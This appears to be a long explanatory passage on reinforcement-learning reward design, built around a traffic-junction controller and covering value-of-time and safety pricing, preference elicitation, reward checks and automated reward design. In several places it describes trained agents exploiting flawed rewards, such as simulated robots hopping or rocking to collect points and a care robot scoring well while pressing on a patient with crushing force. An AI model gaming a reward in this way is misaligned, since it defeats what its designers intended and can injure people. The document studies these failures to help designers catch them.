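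A driver's minute is then worth 36 cents and a pedestrian's minute at the kerb 73 cents, compared with 50 cents and nothing in the junction's reward. Official prices still leave open whose time to count. If only drivers count, plan X wins, because plan Y costs 40 cents for each minute it saves and a driver's minute is worth 36. USDOT's average car carries 1.52 people, so if passengers count too, a minute of a car's delay is worth 55 cents and plan Y wins. If pedestrians are also counted, at 73 cents a minute, plan X wins again.

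A price for safety adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, and is not the amount for which any of them would agree to die. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

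USDOT's slides show how heavily this figure can weigh. In an invented example, a road crosses a railway line, and each day 1,000 cars wait there for an average of two minutes. The annual cost of the delay is

(2 / 60) × 1,000 × 1.52 × $21.80 × 365 = $403,155

The crossing has also had seven deaths in ten years. At $13.7 million per death in 2024 dollars, preventing them is worth $9.59 million a year, about 24 times the value of the delay. One more or one fewer recorded death would change that annual figure by more than three times the value of the delay.

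At the junction, plan Y beats plan X by $5 a day under the original reward. An added 1-in-2.8-million chance of a death each day, or about one death every 7,800 years, would cancel that advantage. A traffic simulator is unlikely to detect a difference that small, and putting the right price on safety helps little if nobody can estimate how the plans differ in risk.

### Willingness to pay depends on income

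The main objection to monetary values is that people with more money can pay more for the same relief. USDOT sets values of time as percentages of hourly income, according to its *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*. California's figure in the Caltrans comparison, $16.45 an hour, is almost exactly half of the state's average wage of $32.94. If an analyst applied such a percentage to each traveller's own income, an hour's delay for someone who earns $60 an hour would count twice as much as for someone who earns $30, even if both minded the delay equally. Britain's official transport data also include values of time by income band, according to the government notice *Forthcoming change*.

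USDOT uses nationwide averages, so a rich traveller's hour counts the same as a poor traveller's. Its 2024 guidance suggests that this can partly or fully address the problem. At the junction it would solve only part of the problem at best, because the controller saves time by using fuel that drivers pay for. At 36 cents a minute, it will use a dollar's worth of fuel to save three minutes, even for a low-paid driver who would rather keep the dollar.

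One possible remedy is distributional weights, which count a dollar gained or lost by a poorer person as more than a dollar. USDOT recommended no particular method for applying them, because analysts would need detailed data on the incomes of everyone affected and on who ultimately receives the benefits. But it encouraged applicants to report effects on different groups separately, and warned that a project with positive net benefits can leave some people worse off.

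Some things have no official price. USDOT's 2024 guidance recommended no method for valuing wildlife and invited applicants to describe the effects in words if they couldn't measure them. A reward function can't include a written description, so anything without a price gets a weight of zero. A price can also be withdrawn even if people's concern about the climate hasn't changed. The 2024 guidance valued a metric ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2026 at $250. USDOT stopped recommending any value in May 2025, following an executive order, and the Caltrans comparison now lists the federal figure as $0.

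### Choosing terms from a causal graph

After the interviews, a designer may have more measurable outcomes than a reward can conveniently include. Shi and Knox propose an algorithm for choosing among them. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, marks the outcomes that matter, and assigns every variable a measurement cost. A variable is covered if it is in the reward or if all its direct causes are covered, but a variable with no causes in the graph has to be in the reward. The algorithm finds the selection with the lowest total measurement cost that covers every marked outcome.

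Suppose stopping and starting causes both fuel use and brake wear. It costs 1 unit to count stops, 3 to measure fuel use and 5 to inspect the brakes. A reward that counts only stops covers both fuel use and wear for 1 unit, instead of the 8 needed to measure them separately.

The algorithm treats the arrows like pipes that carry water from the root causes to the marked outcomes. Selecting a variable closes a valve in the pipes and adds the variable's cost to the designer's total. The lowest-cost set of valves that stops all the water is the lowest-cost cover. Finding it is a minimum-cut problem, which has efficient solution methods.

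The result depends on knowing the causes. Engines also burn fuel while idling. If the graph includes idling, at a cost of 2, the lowest-cost cover is stops and idling together, with a total cost of 3. If the designer forgets the arrow from idling to fuel use, the reward penalises only stops, and the controller could do well by keeping stopped cars at a standstill for as long as possible. Causes can also form a loop. Long waits lead people to cross on red, which makes drivers brake, which lengthens queues and waits. Shi and Knox break such loops by fixing an order in time, which means removing one of the arrows.

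Replacing fuel with stops also goes against earlier advice from Knox and colleagues, who tell designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". The replacement is safe if the listed causes fully determine the outcome and their effects add up in fixed proportions. Otherwise the controller can improve the cause without improving the outcome people wanted.

The algorithm covers only the outcomes that the designer has marked. If nobody marked pedestrians' waiting, the cheapest cover may well leave it out.

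### Narrowing the weights with questions

The last step is to find the weights. Shi and Knox assume that the reward is a weighted sum and treat every possible set of weights as a point in a region. In each preference query, a person says which of two outcomes is better, and the answer rules out part of the region. The algorithm chooses queries that cut the region close to its middle, so that either answer removes a large part of it.

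Suppose the designer fixes the weight on fuel at 1, so the only unknown is the weight on delay, which lies between 0 and 2. The respondent would pay 42 cents to save a minute but has never thought of it as a number. Each question is whether 60 more minutes of drivers' delay would be worse than a certain amount of extra fuel.

| Extra fuel, compared with 60 minutes of delay | Which is worse? | Factor must lie between |
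|---|---|---|
| $60.00 | Fuel | 0 and 1 |
| $30.00 | Fuel | 0 and 0.5 |
| $15.00 | Delay | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| $22.50 | Delay | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| $26.25 | Fuel | 0.375 and 0.4375 |

Each answer halves the range, so five answers narrow it to 2 / 2⁵ = $0.0625 a minute, or $3.75 an hour. Eight answers would narrow it to less than one cent a minute.

Five answers are not enough to choose between plans X and Y, because the switching point of 0.4 lies inside the remaining range. If the designer already knew those two plans, one question would be enough: is saving 50 minutes worth $20 of fuel? But nobody knows before training which plans the controller will find.

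With more objectives, the region has more dimensions. For n objectives, the number of questions grows in proportion to n × log(nR / ε), where R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. Halving ε therefore adds only a fixed number of questions for a given n. Each question also gets harder as objectives are added, because an efficient cut usually changes every objective at once. A respondent might have to compare 12 minutes less waiting for pedestrians plus $3 more fuel with 9 minutes less delay for drivers. Shi and Knox expect n to be small, but Hayes and colleagues mention a study with about seventeen objectives for the purchase of a single military tank.

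Shi and Knox construct the outcomes from scratch instead of taking them from recordings, like a game of "would you rather". This lets the algorithm ask exactly the question it needs, and the designer can round the figures or move them closer to familiar situations. But some of the outcomes may be impossible at a real junction, and people may find it hard to say what they would prefer in a situation that can't arise. (Choosing among trained policies avoids this difficulty, but it comes after training.)

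Assuming a weighted sum also affects the choice of questions. If the assumption is correct, questions about 10-minute and 60-minute delays give the same price per minute, so the algorithm can ask about whichever is easier to imagine. Suppose instead that someone puts the cost of a 10-minute delay at $2 and a 60-minute delay at $40, because short delays hardly matter. Questions about 10 minutes would put the factor near 0.2, and questions about 60 minutes would put it near 0.67. Each set of answers would look consistent on its own. The questions also don't distinguish one driver losing an hour from 60 drivers losing a minute each.

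Shi and Knox present the method's theory but report no experiments with people or simulated respondents. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) tests a related method, in which language models discuss a task to propose the terms of a reward. The method then fits the reward to preferences without running the system in its environment. The resulting rewards were closer to a known correct reward than those a language model wrote directly from the same description. The preferences came from the correct reward or from a language model, so the results are evidence about the fitting but don't show whether people can answer such questions reliably.

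### When respondents make mistakes

Shi and Knox say that their method never produces conflicting answers, because each question concerns something the earlier answers left open. But if no question is ever repeated, the method can't detect a wrong answer.

Suppose the respondent who values a minute at 42 cents misreads the first question and says that 60 minutes of delay would be worse than $60 of fuel. The range becomes $1 to $2 a minute. The respondent answers the other four questions honestly, saying each time that the fuel is worse, so the range shrinks to between $1 and $1.0625. No two answers conflict, but the resulting price is about two and a half times the true value. Any single mistake excludes the true value from the range, and later answers cannot bring it back. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all five are right only 59% of the time.

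Active preference learning also chooses its questions to be informative, but allows for mistakes. Shi and Knox compare their method with a version that Dorsa Sadigh and three colleagues published in 2017, which keeps a probability for each possible set of weights. An answer makes some weights less likely without ruling them out. In a simplified example, the factor is equally likely to be above or below 1, and answers are right 90% of the time. After the mistaken first answer, the probability that the factor is below 1 falls to 10%. If the respondent then answers the same question correctly twice, the odds become

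(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) : (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 9 : 1

and the probability rises to 90%. The price of this protection is more questions and a less definite answer. Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that their own method gives definite weights instead of probable ones, and for a careful respondent with few objectives that may be right. For a survey of tired commuters, the probabilities seem safer.

Allowing for mistakes in people's answers works only if the mistakes are roughly random. If respondents regularly underestimate how long a five-minute wait at the kerb feels, more questions of the same kind will narrow the algorithm's estimate around the wrong weight. A designer can at least repeat a few early questions and set some answers aside to test the finished reward.

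### How stable are elicited weights?

Even careful answers depend on how the designer presents the objectives. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested whether people change their judgements of importance when the range of outcomes changes. People adjusted their judgements too little, which is the error that led to a price of $50 for a pedestrian's minute. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found that when they divided an objective into several parts, people gave the parts more weight in total than they gave the undivided objective. A survey that split drivers' costs into fuel, tyres, brakes and delay, but listed pedestrians' waiting as one item, would therefore tend to favour drivers.

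A designer can test for both effects with little extra effort by giving half the respondents a different range or a different list. If the weights from the two halves fall on either side of a switching point, the choice of plan depends on the survey's wording.

A person's weights can also change. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter who normally balances time against cost but cares more about time before an important meeting. They recommend systems that can switch between policies as preferences change, without being retrained.

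Official values do not reflect this kind of change. USDOT raised its value of a statistical life from $9.1 million in 2012 dollars to $14.2 million in 2025 dollars by adjusting for prices and real incomes, under a method it adopted in 2013. Britain's values of travel time come from a national study of 2014 to 2015, and the official data book also adjusts them to later years. These adjustments account for changes in the economy, but they would not show whether people mind waiting more than they did a decade ago.

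### When people disagree

Averaging looks like a neutral way to combine different answers. Suppose one person would pay 20 cents to save a minute of drivers' delay and another would pay $1.60, for an average of 90 cents. At that rate, the controller chooses plan Y over plan X and the third plan from the earlier example ($96 of fuel and 20 minutes of delay).

The designer could just as well have asked how many minutes of delay each person would accept to save a dollar. The same two people would answer 5 and 0.625 minutes, which average to about 2.8 minutes per dollar, or 36 cents a minute. With that weight the controller follows plan X, even though neither person's preferences have changed. Averaging cents per minute gives more influence to the person who would pay more, while averaging minutes per dollar gives more to the person who would pay less.

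One argument for the first average is that it selects the plan with the lowest total cost when each person states the costs in dollars. That plan, Y, is also a reasonable compromise because it is both people's second choice. But if the person who would pay $1.60 is just richer, the average has the same problem as willingness to pay.

Who is asked matters as much as the formula. Suppose all 200 drivers and 20 pedestrians who use the junction in an hour are asked what a pedestrian's minute is worth, and every driver says 3 cents while every pedestrian says 50 cents.

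| Way of combining the answers | Value of a pedestrian's minute | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 220 people | 7.3 cents | Y |
| Median (the middle answer) | 3 cents | Y |
| Average of the two groups' averages | 26.5 cents | X |
| Pedestrians' answers only | 50 cents | X |

With the median, no one gains influence by giving an extreme answer, but here the pedestrians' answers have no effect on the result. The last row may seem biased, but the usual way to value drivers' time is to ask drivers. If both groups value their own time, both have a reason to exaggerate.

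The halving method works especially poorly for mixed groups because it assumes a single set of preferences. If different people answer successive questions, each answer rules out values that others hold. In the earlier disagreement, the person who would pay $1.60 to save a minute could answer the first question and rule out every price below $1, including the 20 cents that the other person would pay.

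A designer can instead find a range of weights for each group and compare it with the switching points. If drivers had said 10 cents, both groups' values would have been above the switching point of about 8 cents, and plan X would have been chosen under every rule in the table. Because drivers said 3 cents, the groups favour different plans, and whoever picks the rule for combining their answers also picks the plan.

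## How can a reward be checked before training?

After choosing a reward's terms and weights, the designer can invent a few outcomes, calculate the return each would earn, and check whether people agree with the resulting ranking. This takes an afternoon, while training can take days and shows only the behaviour that one system learned. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward, most of which need no trained policy.

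| Check | What the designer looks for | Needs a trained policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of behaving instead of a result | No |
| Preference order | Two outcomes that the reward ranks the opposite way from nearly everyone | No |
| Indifference point | A willingness to gamble that people would not share | No |
| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | Yes |
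| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that appears in no term | No |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms that measure the same thing | No |
| Trial and error | Weights that somebody tuned until a trained system behaved well | No, only a record of how the designer worked |
| Incomplete description | An unstated discount factor, time step or rule for ending a run | No |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing any of the last four is a warning that the reward needs a closer look.

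The junction's reward, −(F + 0.5 D), has no shaping terms, since fuel, wear and delay are all results that drivers care about. A car idling at a red light adds to both F and D, but the terms aren't redundant, because its driver loses both money and time. Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs would be redundant, because both count damage to the car. The reward fails the check for missing outcomes because it omits pedestrians' waiting. The formula also doesn't fully define the problem, since it gives neither a discount factor nor a rule for waits still going on when the day ends.

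Designers usually discover loopholes by watching a trained system do something odd. Knox and colleagues suggest calculating the return for what the system did and for the same run without the odd behaviour. If the run with the odd behaviour has the higher return, the reward probably encourages that behaviour.

### Crashing or staying parked

To check a preference order, the designer needs two outcomes that almost everyone would rank the same way. For self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Staying parked is useless, but it is surely better than a certain crash.

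A reward can easily get this wrong. Suppose it gives 1 point for each percent of the route completed and deducts 30 points for a crash. The car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 30 = 20 points, and the parked car scores 0.

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, all published by 2021. They judged that 13 of the rewards included shaping. They studied ten of the papers in detail, nine of which gave enough information to score the two cars. Seven of those nine rewards gave the car that crashed the higher score. Eight teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all had tuned them by trial and error. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run, so Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the other teams.

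Software can do some of these comparisons. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents a reward's rules as a small state machine, and a program then searches for situations that break a stated requirement. For example, the comfort reward must fall when the car accelerates or turns at more than 80% of its maximum. If the program finds a violation, it returns the example, and the designer can fix the reward before training. The program checks only the requirements someone has written, so it would detect that a reward omits pedestrians only if a requirement mentioned them.

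### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can score a certain crash below staying parked and still allow far too much risk. The indifference point, which is the probability of success at which a gamble has the same expected reward as a safe alternative, shows how much risk the reward allows.

Suppose a car's reward gives 100 for arriving and deducts 0.5 for each minute of delay. A trip with 20 minutes of delay then scores 100 − 10 = 90. A crash scores −1,000 and staying parked scores 0. If p is the probability of arriving safely, driving and staying parked are equally good when

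90p − 1,000(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 1,000 / 1,090, or about 0.917. The reward therefore prefers driving to staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than 8.3% of its trips, or about one in 12. If each trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 116 kilometres.

The calculation is useful because a penalty of 1,000 looks more severe next to a reward of 100 than it is. For trips to break even at one crash in a million, the penalty would have to be 90 × 999,999, or almost 90 million. The weight on delay matters much less here. Doubling it to 1.0 lowers the value of a successful trip to 80, and trips still break even with a crash on one in 13 or 14.

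Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine driving rewards and compared the results with human drivers. As a very low standard, they estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash, by multiplying the crash rate for that age group by 37. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than this. Even the strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where the comparison isn't fair.)

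One argument for low crash penalties is that an untrained driving system crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can start low and rise to its true value as the driving improves. However, this doesn't help the system learn about very rare crashes. If one trip in a million ends in a crash, a training run of 100,000 trips has about a 90% chance of containing no crashes.

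Designers also have no official figure to put into the calculation. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that existing safety standards for cars don't define safety in a way that designers can apply to a reward. It also points out that the simplest safety term, a fixed penalty for a collision, scores a near miss the same as a careful drive. A car that passes ten centimetres from a cyclist has put the cyclist in danger, so a near miss belongs among the invented outcomes.

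The junction's reward has no indifference point for harm to pedestrians, because it omits them and so accepts any risk to them.

### Newer driving rewards

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey on newer rewards, but anyone can do the arithmetic when a paper gives its formula. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and deducts 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. A car that crashes halfway and stops scores −0.75, which is correctly worse than the 0 for staying parked. But cars in the paper can continue after a collision, and one that crashes once and then arrives scores 0.25, which is better than staying parked. The result depends on the rule for ending a run, which is one reason to ask for a complete description.

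*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives a car 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At the strictest setting, C = 1, the penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second is 2 points. Counting only these two terms, a car that passes nine waypoints and then crashes at that speed scores 0.25, while a parked car scores 0. At the average value of C, a car needs only five waypoints before the same crash to outscore the parked car.

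Both papers train drivers in simulation, and the second varies its penalties to create traffic with different kinds of driver. Reckless simulated drivers may be useful for that, but the same rewards would poorly represent what people want from a real car. Two examples are also little evidence of how common the problem is today.

### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

A single bad comparison shows that a reward has a flaw, but a designer who is choosing between two flawed rewards needs a measure of how far each agrees with people. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. (A trajectory is a record of one run.) A person says which of two trajectories is better, for many pairs, and the designer works out which trajectory in each pair has the higher return. The coefficient is

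(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

In their example, a safe arrival has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This gamble has a higher return than staying parked, but most people wouldn't prefer it. Four options make six pairs, and the ranking by return matches people's preferences on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

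The coefficient counts every disagreement equally. A reward that made a car too timid, by ranking staying parked above even a safe arrival, would also score 0.67, so the designer still has to look at which pairs the reward ranks wrongly.

A harmless shaping term, such as the junction's matching bonus and penalty for changes in the queue, doesn't affect the coefficient if the designer compares runs that start from the same conditions. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't affect it either. The coefficient should stay the same in both cases because the best policy doesn't change.

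Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps by asking 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards. The rewards were for Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world where an agent tries to spend as little time hungry as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants saw how an expert had supposedly ranked 12 trajectories. Given only the reward functions and this ranking, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. The figure was 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when a chart of the rankings was added. They also reported less mental effort.

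The "expert" was the task's own score, which also determined which agents were better. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is consistent and correct. Rankings from people who contradict each other, or who care about something the score omits, would be a harder test.

A second study, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), had 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. This time one of the researchers judged pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of the pairs. Five participants saw the return for each clip, and six saw the coefficient as well. Landers trained with the second group's rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the first group's. Because the groups were so small, both averages are uncertain by nearly 20 percentage points.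 Participants still adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. The researchers also assumed that the eight terms were enough to describe the task, so the study didn't test whether participants would notice a missing one.

It is less clear how many comparisons a designer needs. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients based on 12 trajectories closely matched those based on 1,200. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked the harder question of whether the coefficient predicts which rewards will produce the preferred drivers after training in a realistic racing game. Its predictions were comfortably better than chance only with about 100 comparisons. Their system used the coefficient to choose which rewards to train with but never had more than 40 comparisons, so they concluded that choosing rewards this way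 probably hadn't helped much.

### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers judge a reward by training with it. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. In 2026, Shi and Knox still called the practice common, though they cited this earlier research rather than a new survey.

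A reward that works with one learning algorithm can fail with another. Booth and colleagues trained agents in Hungry-Thirsty with 5,196 different rewards, ranked the rewards by how well the agents did, then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the rankings for different discount factors scored between 0.04 and 0.12, and those for different learning rates scored 0.11. The rankings for different algorithms, tested with a smaller set of 107 rewards, scored at most 0.25.

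Agents given one reward were free of hunger for 232,055 of a million steps with the DDQN algorithm, but for only 107 with A2C. Further runs narrowed the gap but confirmed it was real. A designer who had tested the reward only with A2C would have rejected it.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts an hour each to train the best agent they could, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed to do the task properly in at least one layout of the grid. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but many failed when they were in opposite corners. Of 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a lenient definition of overfitting, since the earlier reward had to do better with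 only one algorithm. But with DDQN, one expert's discarded reward scored 138,092 and the submitted one scored 1,031.

Many of the mistakes came from scoring each situation by how good it seemed, without adding up the points over a whole run. One expert gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. An agent that stays by the water collects 0.3 on most steps, and the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat. Adding up the points for one imagined run at the water and one at the food could have exposed the mistake before training.

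Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune shaping terms this way, since these terms only help the system learn. They may also change the reward when they learn something about what they want by watching a system. Seeing pedestrians stranded at the junction would be a good reason to add W, but faster learning by one algorithm would not be a good reason to raise the weight on fuel.

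### Automated reward design

Language models can now do the trial and error of reward design. A model writes several reward functions as code, a learning algorithm trains a policy with each, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces a benchmark called BIRD for comparing such systems. One of them, CARD, automates the comparison of preference orders. It keeps runs from earlier rounds and, before training with a new reward, checks whether that reward ranks the successful runs above the failed ones.

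The researchers compared six published systems on simulated robot tasks and tested 30 design choices, only four of which clearly helped. They combined a few simple choices into two systems that scored highest overall. To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so in the way they expected.

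The two raters mostly agreed about completion (a correlation of 0.83) but agreed less about naturalness (0.54). Their completion ratings followed the benchmark's scores fairly well for simple tasks such as pressing a button (0.78), but the correlation fell to 0.36 for robots that care for patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. On walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 policies earned more than three quarters of the available reward, and the raters considered all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand that earned about as much, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. The flaw was therefore in the benchmark's reward, not an accident of training.

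In a simulated care task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the main reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers say this would cause severe pain. The policy did badly on the benchmark's separate score for the patient's preferences. Watching a video might not have revealed the problem, because contact force is hard to see.

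Two raters who are also authors can't establish how often such failures happen, but one example is enough to show that a run can score high even though it injures someone. A designer could have checked for this failure before training by inventing two runs, one where the robot scratches the itch with crushing force and one where it touches the arm gently and misses. If the reward function scores the first run higher, the penalty on force is too low or missing.

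### A table for the junction

A designer can make the same kind of comparison for the junction by inventing four possible days. Two of them match plans X and Y. On the third day, the lights never stop traffic for pedestrians, and on the fourth, they stop it soon after anyone presses the button. The figures only need to be plausible. The costs in the lower rows use the original weight of 0.5 on delay.

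| | Long greens (X) | Frequent switching (Y) | No crossing phase | Crossing on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers' fuel and wear | $40 | $60 | $55 | $50 |
| Drivers' delay | 100 min | 50 min | 45 min | 85 min |
| Pedestrians' waiting | 30 min | 90 min | 900 min | 10 min |
| Affected but uncounted | Cyclists on the side road wait | Residents hear more cars pulling away | People cross on red | Effect on ambulances unknown |
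| Cost as written | 90.0 | 85.0 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| Cost with a pedestrian's minute at 5 cents | 91.5 | 89.5 | 122.5 | 93.0 |
| Cost at 10 cents | 93.0 | 94.0 | 167.5 | 93.5 |
| Cost at 50 cents | 105.0 | 130.0 | 527.5 | 97.5 |

The written reward ranks the day with no crossing phase first, although pedestrians wait 900 minutes. The designer can see this without training anything.

The designer can then vary both weights and see which day gets the highest reward. The last two columns give the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for the original delay weight of 0.5, using two invented panels. A mixed panel of drivers and pedestrians ranks crossing on demand first, followed by long greens, frequent switching, and no crossing phase. A panel of drivers ranks them in the opposite order.

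| Pedestrian's minute | Winner, delay at 0.3 | Winner, delay at 0.5 | Winner, delay at 1.0 | Mixed panel | Drivers' panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No crossing phase | No crossing phase | No crossing phase | −1 | 1 |
| 5 cents | Long greens | Frequent switching | Frequent switching | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cents | Long greens | Long greens | Frequent switching | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 50 cents | Crossing on demand | Crossing on demand | Crossing on demand | 1 | −1 |

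The price of drivers' time can affect which option wins only if pedestrians' time is priced between zero and 50 cents a minute, so a council that has settled on 50 cents for pedestrians doesn't need to debate the 0.5. The original reward gets a perfect score against the drivers' ranking and the worst possible score against the mixed panel's, so a coefficient means little unless the designer also reports who did the ranking.

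The row for people nobody has counted can't change any total, because it contains no numbers. Its purpose is to make the designer look for those people. If the residents' entry seems serious, somebody can count loud accelerations and add a row for them. If nobody knows how a plan affects ambulances, the council can ask the ambulance service before approving the reward.

### What only training can reveal

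The four days are guesses about what the controller could do. There may be no policy that provides crossing on demand with only 85 minutes of drivers' delay, or there may be a better policy that nobody thought of. Training may also find a loophole that isn't in the table, or miss the best policy even when the reward is right. The designer can find out only by training several copies, preferably with more than one algorithm, and measuring each group's costs separately.

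Even then, a result may hold only for the conditions in the simulator. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained simulated cars on roads where the other traffic followed the same policy as they did. It used a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road, and a more complex one that also covered things such as comfort and keeping to the lane. Under both rewards, the cars learned to cause few collisions with traffic like themselves, but they did much worse among cars that followed a different driving model, even after 100 billion steps of training. No calculation on either reward would have predicted this, since the failure appeared only when the researchers changed the other drivers. A similar test at the junction would run the trained controller with pedestrians who walk more slowly, arrive in groups or cross on red.
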